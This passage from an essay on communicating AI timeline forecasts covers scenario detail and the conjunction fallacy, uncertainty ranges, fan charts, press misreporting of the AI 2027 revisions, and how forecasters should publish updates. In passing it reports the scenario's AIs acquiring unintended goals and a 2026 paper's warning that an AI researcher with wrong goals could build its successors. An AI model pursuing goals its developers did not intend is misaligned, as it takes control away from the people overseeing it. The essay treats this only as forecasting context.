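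The numbers in a scenario also depend on the rest of the story. The critic thought it implausible that the leading company would earn $140 billion in 2027, when OpenAI expected to earn $125 billion only in 2029. An author replied that the figure assumed AI as capable as the scenario describes, and might be too low in that case, but agreed that it was not a good median forecast. A reader who listed it as a median, without the scenario's assumptions, would be misusing it.

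Writing a scenario can also reveal that a hoped-for outcome is hard to reach. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem needed more time than a pause of two or three months would give. They couldn't find political events that seemed realistic and allowed enough time. The published "slowdown" ending has a shorter pause, which is enough only through luck. One team's failure to find a plausible path doesn't prove that none exists, but separate medians for the length of a pause and the difficulty of the safety problem would not have shown this conflict.

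A scenario can be accurate in useful ways even when much of it is wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite one that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it, he correctly predicted models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. They admit that he got many other things wrong, and without a full count of hits and misses, the scenario is only modest evidence of forecasting skill.

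But choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chose the most likely event would never include a strange one, even though there would be an 84% chance of at least one over the five years from mid-2025 to mid-2030. The uneventful story would have only a 16% chance of being right, though it would still be more likely than any other single sequence of months. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably needed more strange events, though each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

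### Why added detail is persuasive

Each added detail makes a scenario less likely. If a story has ten important events, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11% chance. But details can make a story feel more likely, because they give causes for its events. People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

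Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

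Some critics say the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That explanation doesn't work for an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Nobody saw both versions, so the wording of one couldn't change how people understood the other. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, and they judged the more detailed event to be over three times as likely.

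The theft of the AI model in *AI 2027* could have the same effect. Readers may find a close race between the United States and China easier to believe once they know how China caught up, although the race could also happen without the theft. The authors also had to choose specific goals for the AIs, and Lifland recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader convinced by the story that AI would have those goals would believe something the authors thought was probably false.

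## How do readers understand a median, a range and a date?

Forecasters who publish a median with a range hope readers will take in both. Many worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Psychologists have run large experiments to test whether it does, though mostly with statistics about the present.

### Does a range reduce trust?

In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third saw the estimate with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows each group's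 average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Text | How uncertain the number seems | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but the small fall in trust could have been due to chance. The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

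Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments with 4,249 participants and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source. They then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

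The format of the range may also matter. In the third experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust, even though the top was nearly 13 times the bottom. Giving the range without the central figure lowered trust by about half a point, and so did writing the range as "±99,000", which conveys the same information. The "±" format did not significantly reduce trust in the next experiment, so the difference between formats may not be reliable. But the result does not support the idea that forecasters will seem more trustworthy if they leave out the median.

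However, readers may not notice how wide a range is. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether the range was wide or narrow without something to compare it with. If so, a reader could notice that Steinhardt gave a range for years of work without realizing how much uncertainty a factor of 25 represents.

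Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Giving people a range lowered their trust in a hospitalisation rate by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and had no significant effect on their trust in its source.

Their second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, is closer to forecasting. Half read an estimate of current Covid deaths, and half read a projection of 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Some of those who read the projection also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in either number, but it also didn't make either seem more uncertain. Ranges may do so little harm to trust partly because some readers barely notice them.

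AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, from a group that studies AI forecasts, concludes from the 2020 experiments that giving the public numerical uncertainty "is fine". That is fair for official statistics, but the experiments included no forecasts, and a projection for next week is very different from one for 2030. The evidence on forecasts is also mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future deaths instead of a single number.

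### What readers hear in "likely"

A forecaster could avoid numbers and say that a milestone is "likely" by 2030. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried to make such words precise by giving each a fixed meaning. Verma, Howgego and Padma list these definitions:

| Probability | IPCC phrase |
|---|---|
| over 99% | virtually certain |
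| over 90% | very likely |
| over 66% | likely |
| 33% to 66% | about as likely as not |
| under 33% | unlikely |
| under 10% | very unlikely |
| under 1% | exceptionally unlikely |

Most readers don't use these definitions. In a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, only 27% understood the phrases as the IPCC intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than intended, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. When the researchers gave the numbers as well, the share who understood the phrases correctly rose to 40%.

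One of the researchers told reporters that people's opinions influenced what they thought the words meant. Opinions may have less influence on how people interpret numerical ranges. In an experiment on migration statistics, van der Bles and colleagues found that people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but a range affected them no differently from anyone else.

David Budescu, a psychologist who worked on the 2014 study, asked the IPCC to print a numerical range beside each phrase. In Budescu (2016), "likely" would mean 60% to 85% by default, and authors could narrow that range when the evidence allowed, for example to 65% to 75%.

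Even a reader who knows the IPCC's definitions may not learn enough from the word "unlikely" to decide what to do, because it covers both 5% and 30%. If preparing too late would be nine times as bad for a government as preparing too early, the government should prepare for a 30% chance that AI arrives this year, but can wait if the chance is 5%.

Readers can also misunderstand what a range refers to. The cone on American hurricane maps shows where the storm's centre will probably go, but many people take it for the area the storm will damage. In experiments, some people who saw a range for the day's highest temperature thought its lower end was the temperature at night. Someone who reads "2027 to 2050" in an AI forecast could similarly think the change will begin in 2027 and take 23 years.

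### Fan charts at the Bank of England

Central banks have published uncertain forecasts for decades. In the 1990s, the Bank of England began showing its forecasts as *fan charts*, in which shaded bands spread out from a central line as the forecast extends further into the future. Outcomes in the darker bands are more likely.

The central line of a Bank of England fan chart shows the mode, the outcome that the Monetary Policy Committee thinks most likely if interest rates, government policy and energy prices follow assumed paths. The Bank's staff base the width of the bands on past forecast errors. The committee can then widen or narrow the fan, and tilt it if the risks seem greater on one side.

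A tilted fan can be built by joining halves of two bell curves at the mode. Suppose that the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point below it and 1.5 above it. The chance that inflation will be higher than 2% is then

1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%

The median is about 2.3% and the mean is 2.4%. A reader who mistakes the central line for the median will therefore underestimate the risk of high inflation. Similarly, a reader who treats the most likely year for an AI milestone as the median year will expect the milestone too soon.

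Past errors are a reasonable starting point for the width of a forecast range, but they can mislead when the world changes. The typical (root mean squared) error of the Bank's inflation forecasts for one year ahead was 0.64 percentage points from 2015 to 2019, but 4.60 from spring 2021 to autumn 2023, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A fan based only on the earlier errors would have been far too narrow. Outside forecasters made almost identical errors.

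In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended eliminating its fan charts. The committee's changes to the charts' width and tilt seemed to have little basis in data, so the charts gave a false impression of precision. The committee also adjusted the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment separately, although a change in one should affect the others. Most of the journalists and people in financial markets whom Bernanke interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and the media rarely printed them. He suggested that the Bank instead publish its record of past errors, a discussion of the main risks and some alternative scenarios.

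Bernanke also found that the central forecast did not always represent what the committee expected. In November 2022, the Bank projected a long recession, largely because its rules required it to use interest rates from financial markets, which were probably higher than the rates the committee itself expected. Specialists could allow for this, but the public could easily mistake a projection based on market rates for the committee's opinion.

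The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations. By February 2026, it was publishing scenarios alongside its central projection. In April, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, it published three scenarios and no central forecast. In July, it published a central projection again and said that the risks to inflation were "tilted to the upside".

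Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended both the central forecast and the fan chart in a speech in June. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) argues that a scenario only makes sense as a departure from some baseline, and that leaving out the fan chart hides the uncertainty without removing it.

The Bank's April scenarios, labelled A, B and C, show the risk of leaving the baseline out. Taylor's version of the usual baseline lay between A and B, but a reader might take B for the central forecast. Scenario C assumed energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what markets expected. Taylor suggests giving readers some idea of how probable the scenarios are.

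In the BIS paper *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), Hofmann, Rees and Rottner report that central banks increasingly add scenarios to fan charts. They warn that definite statements will often be wrong, but that too much emphasis on uncertainty can hide what policymakers think.

### What happens after a forecast misses

Most experiments on trust end before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, also tested how 1,600 participants in the UK reacted when a forecast missed. Before the miss, a single number influenced people's expectations of inflation slightly more than a fan chart did. Afterwards, people relied on the single number much less, particularly if inflation had moved away from the Bank's target. The fan chart substantially reduced this loss of influence, and the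 researchers compare using one to taking out insurance on the Bank's reputation.

McMahon and colleagues found that people consistently underestimated how uncertain forecasts were, and that fan charts helped them learn better. In a separate part of the study, they compared fan charts with dot plots, box plots, speedometer dials and plain ranges. Fan charts were the best at showing the expected outcome and the uncertainty together, and both the public and experts understood them well.

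This is better evidence about understanding than the opinions of Bernanke's interviewees, but it doesn't address all his criticisms. A chart that people understand doesn't help if newspapers don't print it, and it can still mislead readers if the committee guessed the width of the range it shows.

In an earlier laboratory experiment, however, Rholes and Petersen (2020) found that adding a full distribution to a single projection made participants' own forecasts less accurate and lowered the central bank's credibility. Participants' expectations affected inflation, as expectations do in real economies, so a precise forecast that everyone believes can help make itself true. AI forecasts mostly lack this advantage, because the date of a milestone depends much less on what newspaper readers expect.

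McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, found that people judging a forecaster gave too much weight to its recent accuracy, especially when that accuracy was poor. If readers of AI forecasts do the same, one conspicuous miss could outweigh several years of good predictions.

### How newspapers reported the *AI 2027* revision

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and in January 2026 several newspapers reported that the people behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their forecast. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline.

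The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors and the publications that had made them:

| Error | Publications |
|---|---|
| Implying that the group had been confident an AI milestone would arrive in 2027 | *Guardian*, *Inc*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Comparing the old most likely year with the new model's output from median inputs | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Comparing the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians | *Washington Post* |
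| Presenting the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's inputs | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |

The forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches top human experts, did move later, as the newspapers reported, but by less than five years. The delay looked like five years because the newspapers compared different kinds of date.

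| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |

(The changes treat a year given alone as the middle of that year, as the group does.)

The group accepts some responsibility for the second and third errors, which it calls "tricky" to avoid given how it had reported its figures. Its website explained, at the top left, that the dates came from Lifland's inputs. But Kokotajlo was the better-known forecaster, and a journalist in a hurry could easily assume that the first number on the page was his. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

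The Bank of England had the same problem in November 2022, when its rules produced a forecast that its committee probably didn't believe. Bernanke advised attaching explanations strong enough to "penetrate media coverage", and a note in the corner of a website is too weak to do that.

The reports also left out most of the history of Kokotajlo's forecasts. According to the group's reconstruction, his median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020, he gave about a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, and from late 2022 to early 2025 his median for AGI was 2027. The change in January 2026 was therefore small compared with his earlier ones, and returned his forecast to about where it had been five years before.

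A reader commented on the group's post that forecasters should agree on standard words for probabilities. The IPCC's experience suggests this would help only a little, and the newspapers' main mistakes were about which number they were reading.

### Marcus and the "postponed" scenario

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, had reached a stronger conclusion two months before the newspapers. In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He said the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in President Trump's second term. He added that even Kokotajlo now agreed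 with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

With a median of around 2030, the odds of AGI arriving within the decade were close to even, so the last claim makes the two sound more alike than they were. The claim about Trump's term doesn't follow from the revision. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 28% chance of AGI arriving before the term ends in January 2029. Marcus may have his own reasons for ruling that out, but he treated a later median as though it ruled out earlier dates.

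Marcus has a stronger complaint about how people used the scenario. Vice President Vance had mentioned *AI 2027*, and Marcus says that American policy rested on the idea that AGI was imminent. He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry when he learned of the revision. If officials took 2027 as a firm forecast, some of the scenario's most important readers missed its statements of uncertainty.

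When the scenario came out, Marcus also wrote that events had only a very small chance of going exactly as it described. That criticism is fair, and it applies to any story with so many details. But AGI is much more likely to arrive in 2027 than the whole story is to come true, and moving the median later does not rule out either one.

### Is a named year a deadline?

In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that almost everyone would understand "4 years" as something like three to five years. Academics may intend a named year as a median, but he thinks most people treat it as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

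A reader who heard "4 years" in the way Ord describes would be nearly certain that the event Kokotajlo forecast would happen three to five years from early 2026, between early 2029 and early 2031. Kokotajlo's distribution gives that period a probability of only about a quarter.

The experiments support part of Ord's claim. McMahon and colleagues found that people underestimate the uncertainty in forecasts and lose confidence after a miss, as he would predict. But participants in the UK Covid study rated a projection as more uncertain than a current estimate even when they saw no range with either. People evidently know that the future is more uncertain than the present, though they may still imagine far too narrow a range.

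None of these experiments tests whether readers treat a forecast date as a deadline. Inflation will have some value next year, so a forecast of it can be too high or too low, but an AI milestone may not have happened by the forecast date. Readers might forgive an early arrival more easily than a late one. The inflation experiment found a different asymmetry, in which people reacted most strongly to errors that moved inflation away from the target.

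The reaction to *AI 2027* fits Ord's account only loosely, because Marcus and the newspapers treated a change in the forecast as a failure more than a year before the supposed deadline. They are also a poor sample of readers, since Marcus was already a critic and journalists look for news. These examples show that some readers make the mistake, but not how common it is.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiments on AI forecasts. We don't know what probability people assign to AI arriving by 2028 after they read "median 2030", whether adding "80% range: 2027 to after 2050" changes their answer, or whether officials would do better than the public. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving different groups the same forecast in different forms and asking for the chance of arrival in each presidential term. Measuring trust after a missed forecast would be harder, since researchers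 would have to use a hypothetical scenario in which the date had passed or wait several years for a real miss.

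## How should a forecast that departs sharply from current systems be presented?

Readers tend to judge a forecast by how closely the predicted system resembles the ones they already use. A steep trend extended for seven years leads to a system unlike any of them, so the forecast seems wrong even if the trend is sound. Even Steinhardt, who had done the calculations, wrote that GPT2030's abilities turned out to be surprising, "to me at least".

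In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 were too low, even though many readers had accused him of believing the hype from AI companies' chief executives. He now thinks readers should have expected whatever those executives predicted for the next six months to happen in six to eighteen months.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) thinks the best AI forecasters succeeded largely by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the resulting forecasts sounded like science fiction. But they succeeded on technical questions. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, most of the technical predictions held up, while most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Sounding like science fiction is therefore a poor reason to reject a forecast of training computation, but a somewhat better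 reason to doubt a forecast of how governments will react. A forecaster who makes both kinds of claim should present them separately.

### What to include

The trend should come before the forecast. Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of work sounds less absurd to someone who knows only a chatbot if they first see two numbers from his footnote. In 2020, the computation used to train GPT-3 was enough for 3,400 years of work, and he guessed that GPT-4's was enough for 130,000 in 2023. That is a 38-fold increase in about three years, and his forecast needs only a further 14-fold increase in the next seven. A reader who sees these numbers first can argue about the growth rate instead of only deciding whether to believe the forecast.

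The forecaster should say where each number comes from, because some don't come from a trend. Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute in April 2023 and noted that it had reached about 540 by the time he published. He based his median of 5 times human speed on his view that still faster models would bring little extra practical benefit, not on that rise. Someone who expects AI agents to work for hours without a person reading along has a good reason to choose a higher number.

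Percentiles should be written out in words next to the median. Steinhardt wrote "[range: 0.5x-20x]" in the main text and explained it in a footnote, so a hurried reader could take 20x as the maximum. Writing "a 1 in 4 chance of less than half human speed, and a 1 in 4 chance of more than 20 times" is longer but hard to misread.

A separate, firmer claim gives readers something to rely on if the median is wrong. Steinhardt, for example, doubted that the 2030 system would be "GPT-4 but a bit better". That would hold even if the system worked at only twice human speed or did only 300,000 years of work, and it is enough to justify some preparation. The claim's weakness is that he didn't define "a bit better", although AI systems had exceeded any reasonable definition by late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same kind of claim using probabilities. He puts the chance that AI can fully take over AI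 research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance is clearly mistaken.

Readers also need to know what the forecast assumes. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August 2026 that they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for government action to slow AI. Their supplementary documents implied that the dates did, while some of the forecasters assumed that they did not. The group decided to forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible, which it considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. That is a sensible choice for technical specialists, given Nardo's point about political forecasts, but readers who want to know what will actually happen will have to allow for a slowdown themselves.

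A description of the system's limits makes it easier to imagine. Steinhardt named three obstacles to using GPT2030's labour:

- It would be worse than people at some tasks.
- It would need time and money to collect data from the outside world.
- It would get stuck and need people to steer it.

One suggestion is to describe the forecast system as a "sped-up worker" with an odd mix of skills rather than a sped-up human. It might understand stars and genes much better than people do but still struggle with basic physical tasks. This description is easier to take seriously than one of a machine that is good at everything, and a critic can dispute one limit without rejecting the whole forecast.

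Finally, a forecast for 2030 needs earlier dates on which readers can check it. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but puts the chance that it comes true at about 6%. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for making an imprecise prediction and giving no intermediate ones. It then tries to fill this gap by describing what progress up to 2027 would have to look like.

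Kokotajlo uses *AI 2027* in this way. He writes down a detailed course of events, later estimates how fast reality is moving along it, and adjusts his dates. In August 2026, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implied that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and progress at 60% implied early 2028. A checkpoint is most useful if the forecaster says beforehand which result would move the date and in which direction. Scott Alexander does part of this in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, by listing arguments on both sides. He says AI might take longer to go from human level to superhuman if computing power is short, and less time if AI improves itself. News about either should move his forecast.

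### Steinhardt's list and the November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Steinhardt's post has a question as its title and lists quantities near the top. The next table compares his post with the update's opening summary.

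| | Steinhardt, June 2023 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A question | A prediction for a named year |
| Evidence | Names his methods first, with most calculations in appendices | METR's estimate, in the first paragraph |
| Central claim | Five properties, some with medians | AI that takes over AI research is "likely" in 2027 |
| Uncertainty | 50% ranges for speed and years of work | 35% to 65% for a harder milestone before 2028 |
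| Firmer claim | Not just a slightly better GPT-4 | Modelling errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions |
| Main assumption | The expected course of events, in a footnote | No substantial deliberate slowdown, in the text |
| Earlier dates to check | Metaculus dates for coding and mathematics | Comparison with the dated events of *AI 2027* |

The update's text is much more careful than its title. All the authors think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The range probably reflects differences between the authors, but a reader could also take it as one vague probability.

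Both forecasts apply only if nobody substantially slows development, but the title omits this condition. Suppose that "likely" means a 60% chance without a slowdown, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the first milestone in 2027. The chance that the milestone arrives in 2027 is then 48%, so the title would be slightly more likely to be false than true even if the text were exactly right.

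The condition matters even more because the paper advocates a slowdown. It argues that companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the goals they intend, and that using one with the wrong goals to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. It also argues that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself. It therefore calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies listened, the milestone would not arrive in 2027, and critics could cite the title as another failed prediction. Adding "unless companies slow down" would have guarded against this criticism and made the paper's recommendation clear.

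These reasons justify publishing quickly. The authors said they were doing so because the matter was urgent, warned of possible errors and asked for corrections. They also reported several methods that disagreed. Three of them gave February 2027, July 2027 and mid-2028, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The earliest date came from keeping only the runs of the group's model in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Also requiring that the factor had been only 1.2 in May moved the date to July 2027. The latest date came from extrapolating Anthropic staff's own reports of how much AI helps them.

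The figure of 1.7 combines two estimates from METR: that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). 凤凰网 reports that the authors distinguished between the two. A public chart supports the 1.9, but outsiders have much less evidence for the 80%, and so for the 1.7. More forecasters should tell readers which numbers they can check.

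One comparison in the update is likely to confuse people. In August, the group said progress was at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, it said AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. When the group ran its model along roughly the course of *AI 2027*, the research speed-up reached 1.7 in about April 2027. Both statements can be true, because the first averages many quantities, including revenue and computing power, and the second covers only one. Someone who reads only the two headline figures would think the scenario had gone from too fast to too slow in under three months.

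Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 below 50%. He worried that "some are overreacting" and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. In *AI #195*, he had stated his own view in a way that is hard to misquote, writing that superintelligent researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, and then adding, "We also might not." Naam objects to the evidence as well as the tone, because he thinks such forecasts extend benchmark trends that don't match real work.

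Kokotajlo's announcement on social media spread further than the probabilities did. The American magazine Mother Jones opened an article by quoting his statement that the intelligence explosion would seemingly happen in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". The quotation left out two sentences from the middle, one of which began "If they're right". The article later explained that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence and that OpenAI had found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, but a reader who stopped after the quotations would have missed this. The Chinese headline, by contrast, said that a super AI researcher might arrive as early as next year, which is closer to the update's text than the update's title is.

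Within hours of publication, the update gained the subtitle "Our timelines have shortened", which would have made a better title. The group's 2025 title, *AI 2027*, was also bold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the group really thought things would move that fast, and answered "Sort of no".

### How to publish a revision

A forecaster who publishes often will have to change the numbers often. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, mostly from public statements. The table shows the main changes and adds the November 2026 forecast.

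| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
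| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The earliest entries are rough. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the group guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. His November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself.

Moves of 20 or 30 years look like evidence that the forecasters had no idea what they were doing. Whether they are depends on how much probability they gave to early dates before they moved. A consistent forecaster can't expect her own probability to rise, because if she did, she should raise it now. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later. Suppose that she gives an event a 10% chance. If there were more than a 1 in 5 chance that she would later give it 50%, the average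 would be above 10% even if her probability fell to zero in every other case. In general, if she gives an event probability *p* now,

chance that her probability ever reaches *q* ≤ *p* / *q*

The next table applies this limit to changes that the two forecasters made.

| Forecast | Probability at first | Probability later | Highest chance of such a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI by 2040 | 30% in 2018 | over 50% by November 2020 | 60% |
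| Lifland, AGI by 2036 | just over 10% in 2021 | over 50% by mid-2024 | just over 20% |
| Lifland, AGI by 2036 | about 20% in July 2022 | over 50% by mid-2024 | 40% |
| Lifland, superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | at most about 20% in August 2026 | over 50% in November 2026 | 40% |

The last row is an estimate. Lifland's August percentiles suggest about a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and an AI that can replace all of a company's researchers must also be able to do their coding.

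None of these changes was too large to be consistent with the forecast before it. Lifland's change after 2021 comes closest, but even a consistent forecaster would make one like it up to a fifth of the time. His 2021 numbers also referred to "transformative AI", which may not be the same milestone. Mowshowitz writes that many people who changed their minds in November were correcting an earlier failure to update. That may be true of some of them, but a large change isn't enough to prove it.

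The pattern of changes is slightly more worrying than their size. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, five in the same direction would happen 1 time in 16. He says that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were biased towards them, which may have made him adjust too slowly. The two moves after April 2025 were both to later dates.

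Those later moves also show how one assumption can drive a revision. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the group's new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one, in large part because it projected that AI would speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, METR's estimate of that speed-up was the main reason for moving the dates earlier. A reader who knew in December 2025 how much the forecast depended on the speed-up would have known to watch for new estimates of it.

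Forecasters should write down their reasons when they change a forecast. Lifland reports that he has forgotten why he moved his median to 2038 and then to 2035 in 2024, although he thinks the second change came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. That kind of influence is weaker evidence than a benchmark result, and readers would want to know which of the two led to a new date.

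Forecasters should also compare the old and new forecasts using the same milestone and the same statistic. The November update makes this hard because it leads with a superhuman AI researcher, while the history of earlier forecasts is about AGI. Lifland wrote on social media that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and this like-for-like comparison would have been useful near the top of the update.

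It also helps to say in advance that revisions will go both ways. The AI Futures Project subtitled its first update of 2026 "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which made it harder to present a change as a retreat. One reader of its August update found it "very odd" that the authors gave separate forecasts and wondered whether they were failing to persuade each other. The authors were right to publish their disagreement, which a single agreed date would have hidden. But they could have put a mixture of their forecasts first, so that journalists didn't have to choose one person's number.

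### Lost credibility and lost preparation

A forecaster who names a year risks losing credibility if what they predicted hasn't happened by then. If the year is the median, there is a 50% chance that it won't have happened, even when the forecast is perfect. Other people who warn about AI may lose credibility too. A near date can also lead people to give up useful work. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who drop promising projects that might not pay off fully until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster.

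Softening the forecast also has drawbacks. Readers who hear only that AI "could eventually" do most office work have no reason to prepare this year, and some preparations take years. If the change comes early, the forecaster may also lose credibility because she gave no useful warning. One commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought expects work aimed at early dates to stay fairly useful if AI arrives late, but work aimed at late dates to be less useful if AI arrives early. If so, wrongly naming an early date usually does less harm than wrongly naming a late one, except to people who abandon long projects.

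This is a reason to state early dates clearly, but not with more confidence than the forecaster has. A 30% chance by 2028 is alarming enough to act on, and nobody can fairly call the forecast a failure if 2028 passes without the event. A forecaster who worries about credibility should therefore keep the date and add a probability, instead of replacing the date with a vaguer word.

### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

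The statement "AGI by 2030" leaves out who thinks so, what counts as AGI, how likely it is, what the forecast assumes, and whether December 2030 would count. Alexander's forecast, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes it, is a better start because it defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" before giving a 25% chance by 2027.

Ord suggested telling policymakers who don't think in distributions that the leading forecasters "can't rule out" such AI arriving before 2030, and think it likely to arrive before 2040. He thinks many audiences appreciate honesty about uncertainty, and that scientists' usual habit of staying silent until the evidence is strong is wrong when the stakes are this high.

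The sentence is short, easy to repeat and better than giving a single year. Its second half fits Ord's median of 2038. Its first half is too weak, because "can't rule out" could mean a 1% chance, while Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. A minister who wanted to wait could easily take the sentence as permission. "About a 1 in 5 chance before 2030" would be just as short, though the number should come from a named forecaster, because leading forecasters disagree about it.

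Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast has enough detail for a full rewrite. He has since moved to earlier dates, so this is an example and not his current view. In one sentence, it becomes:

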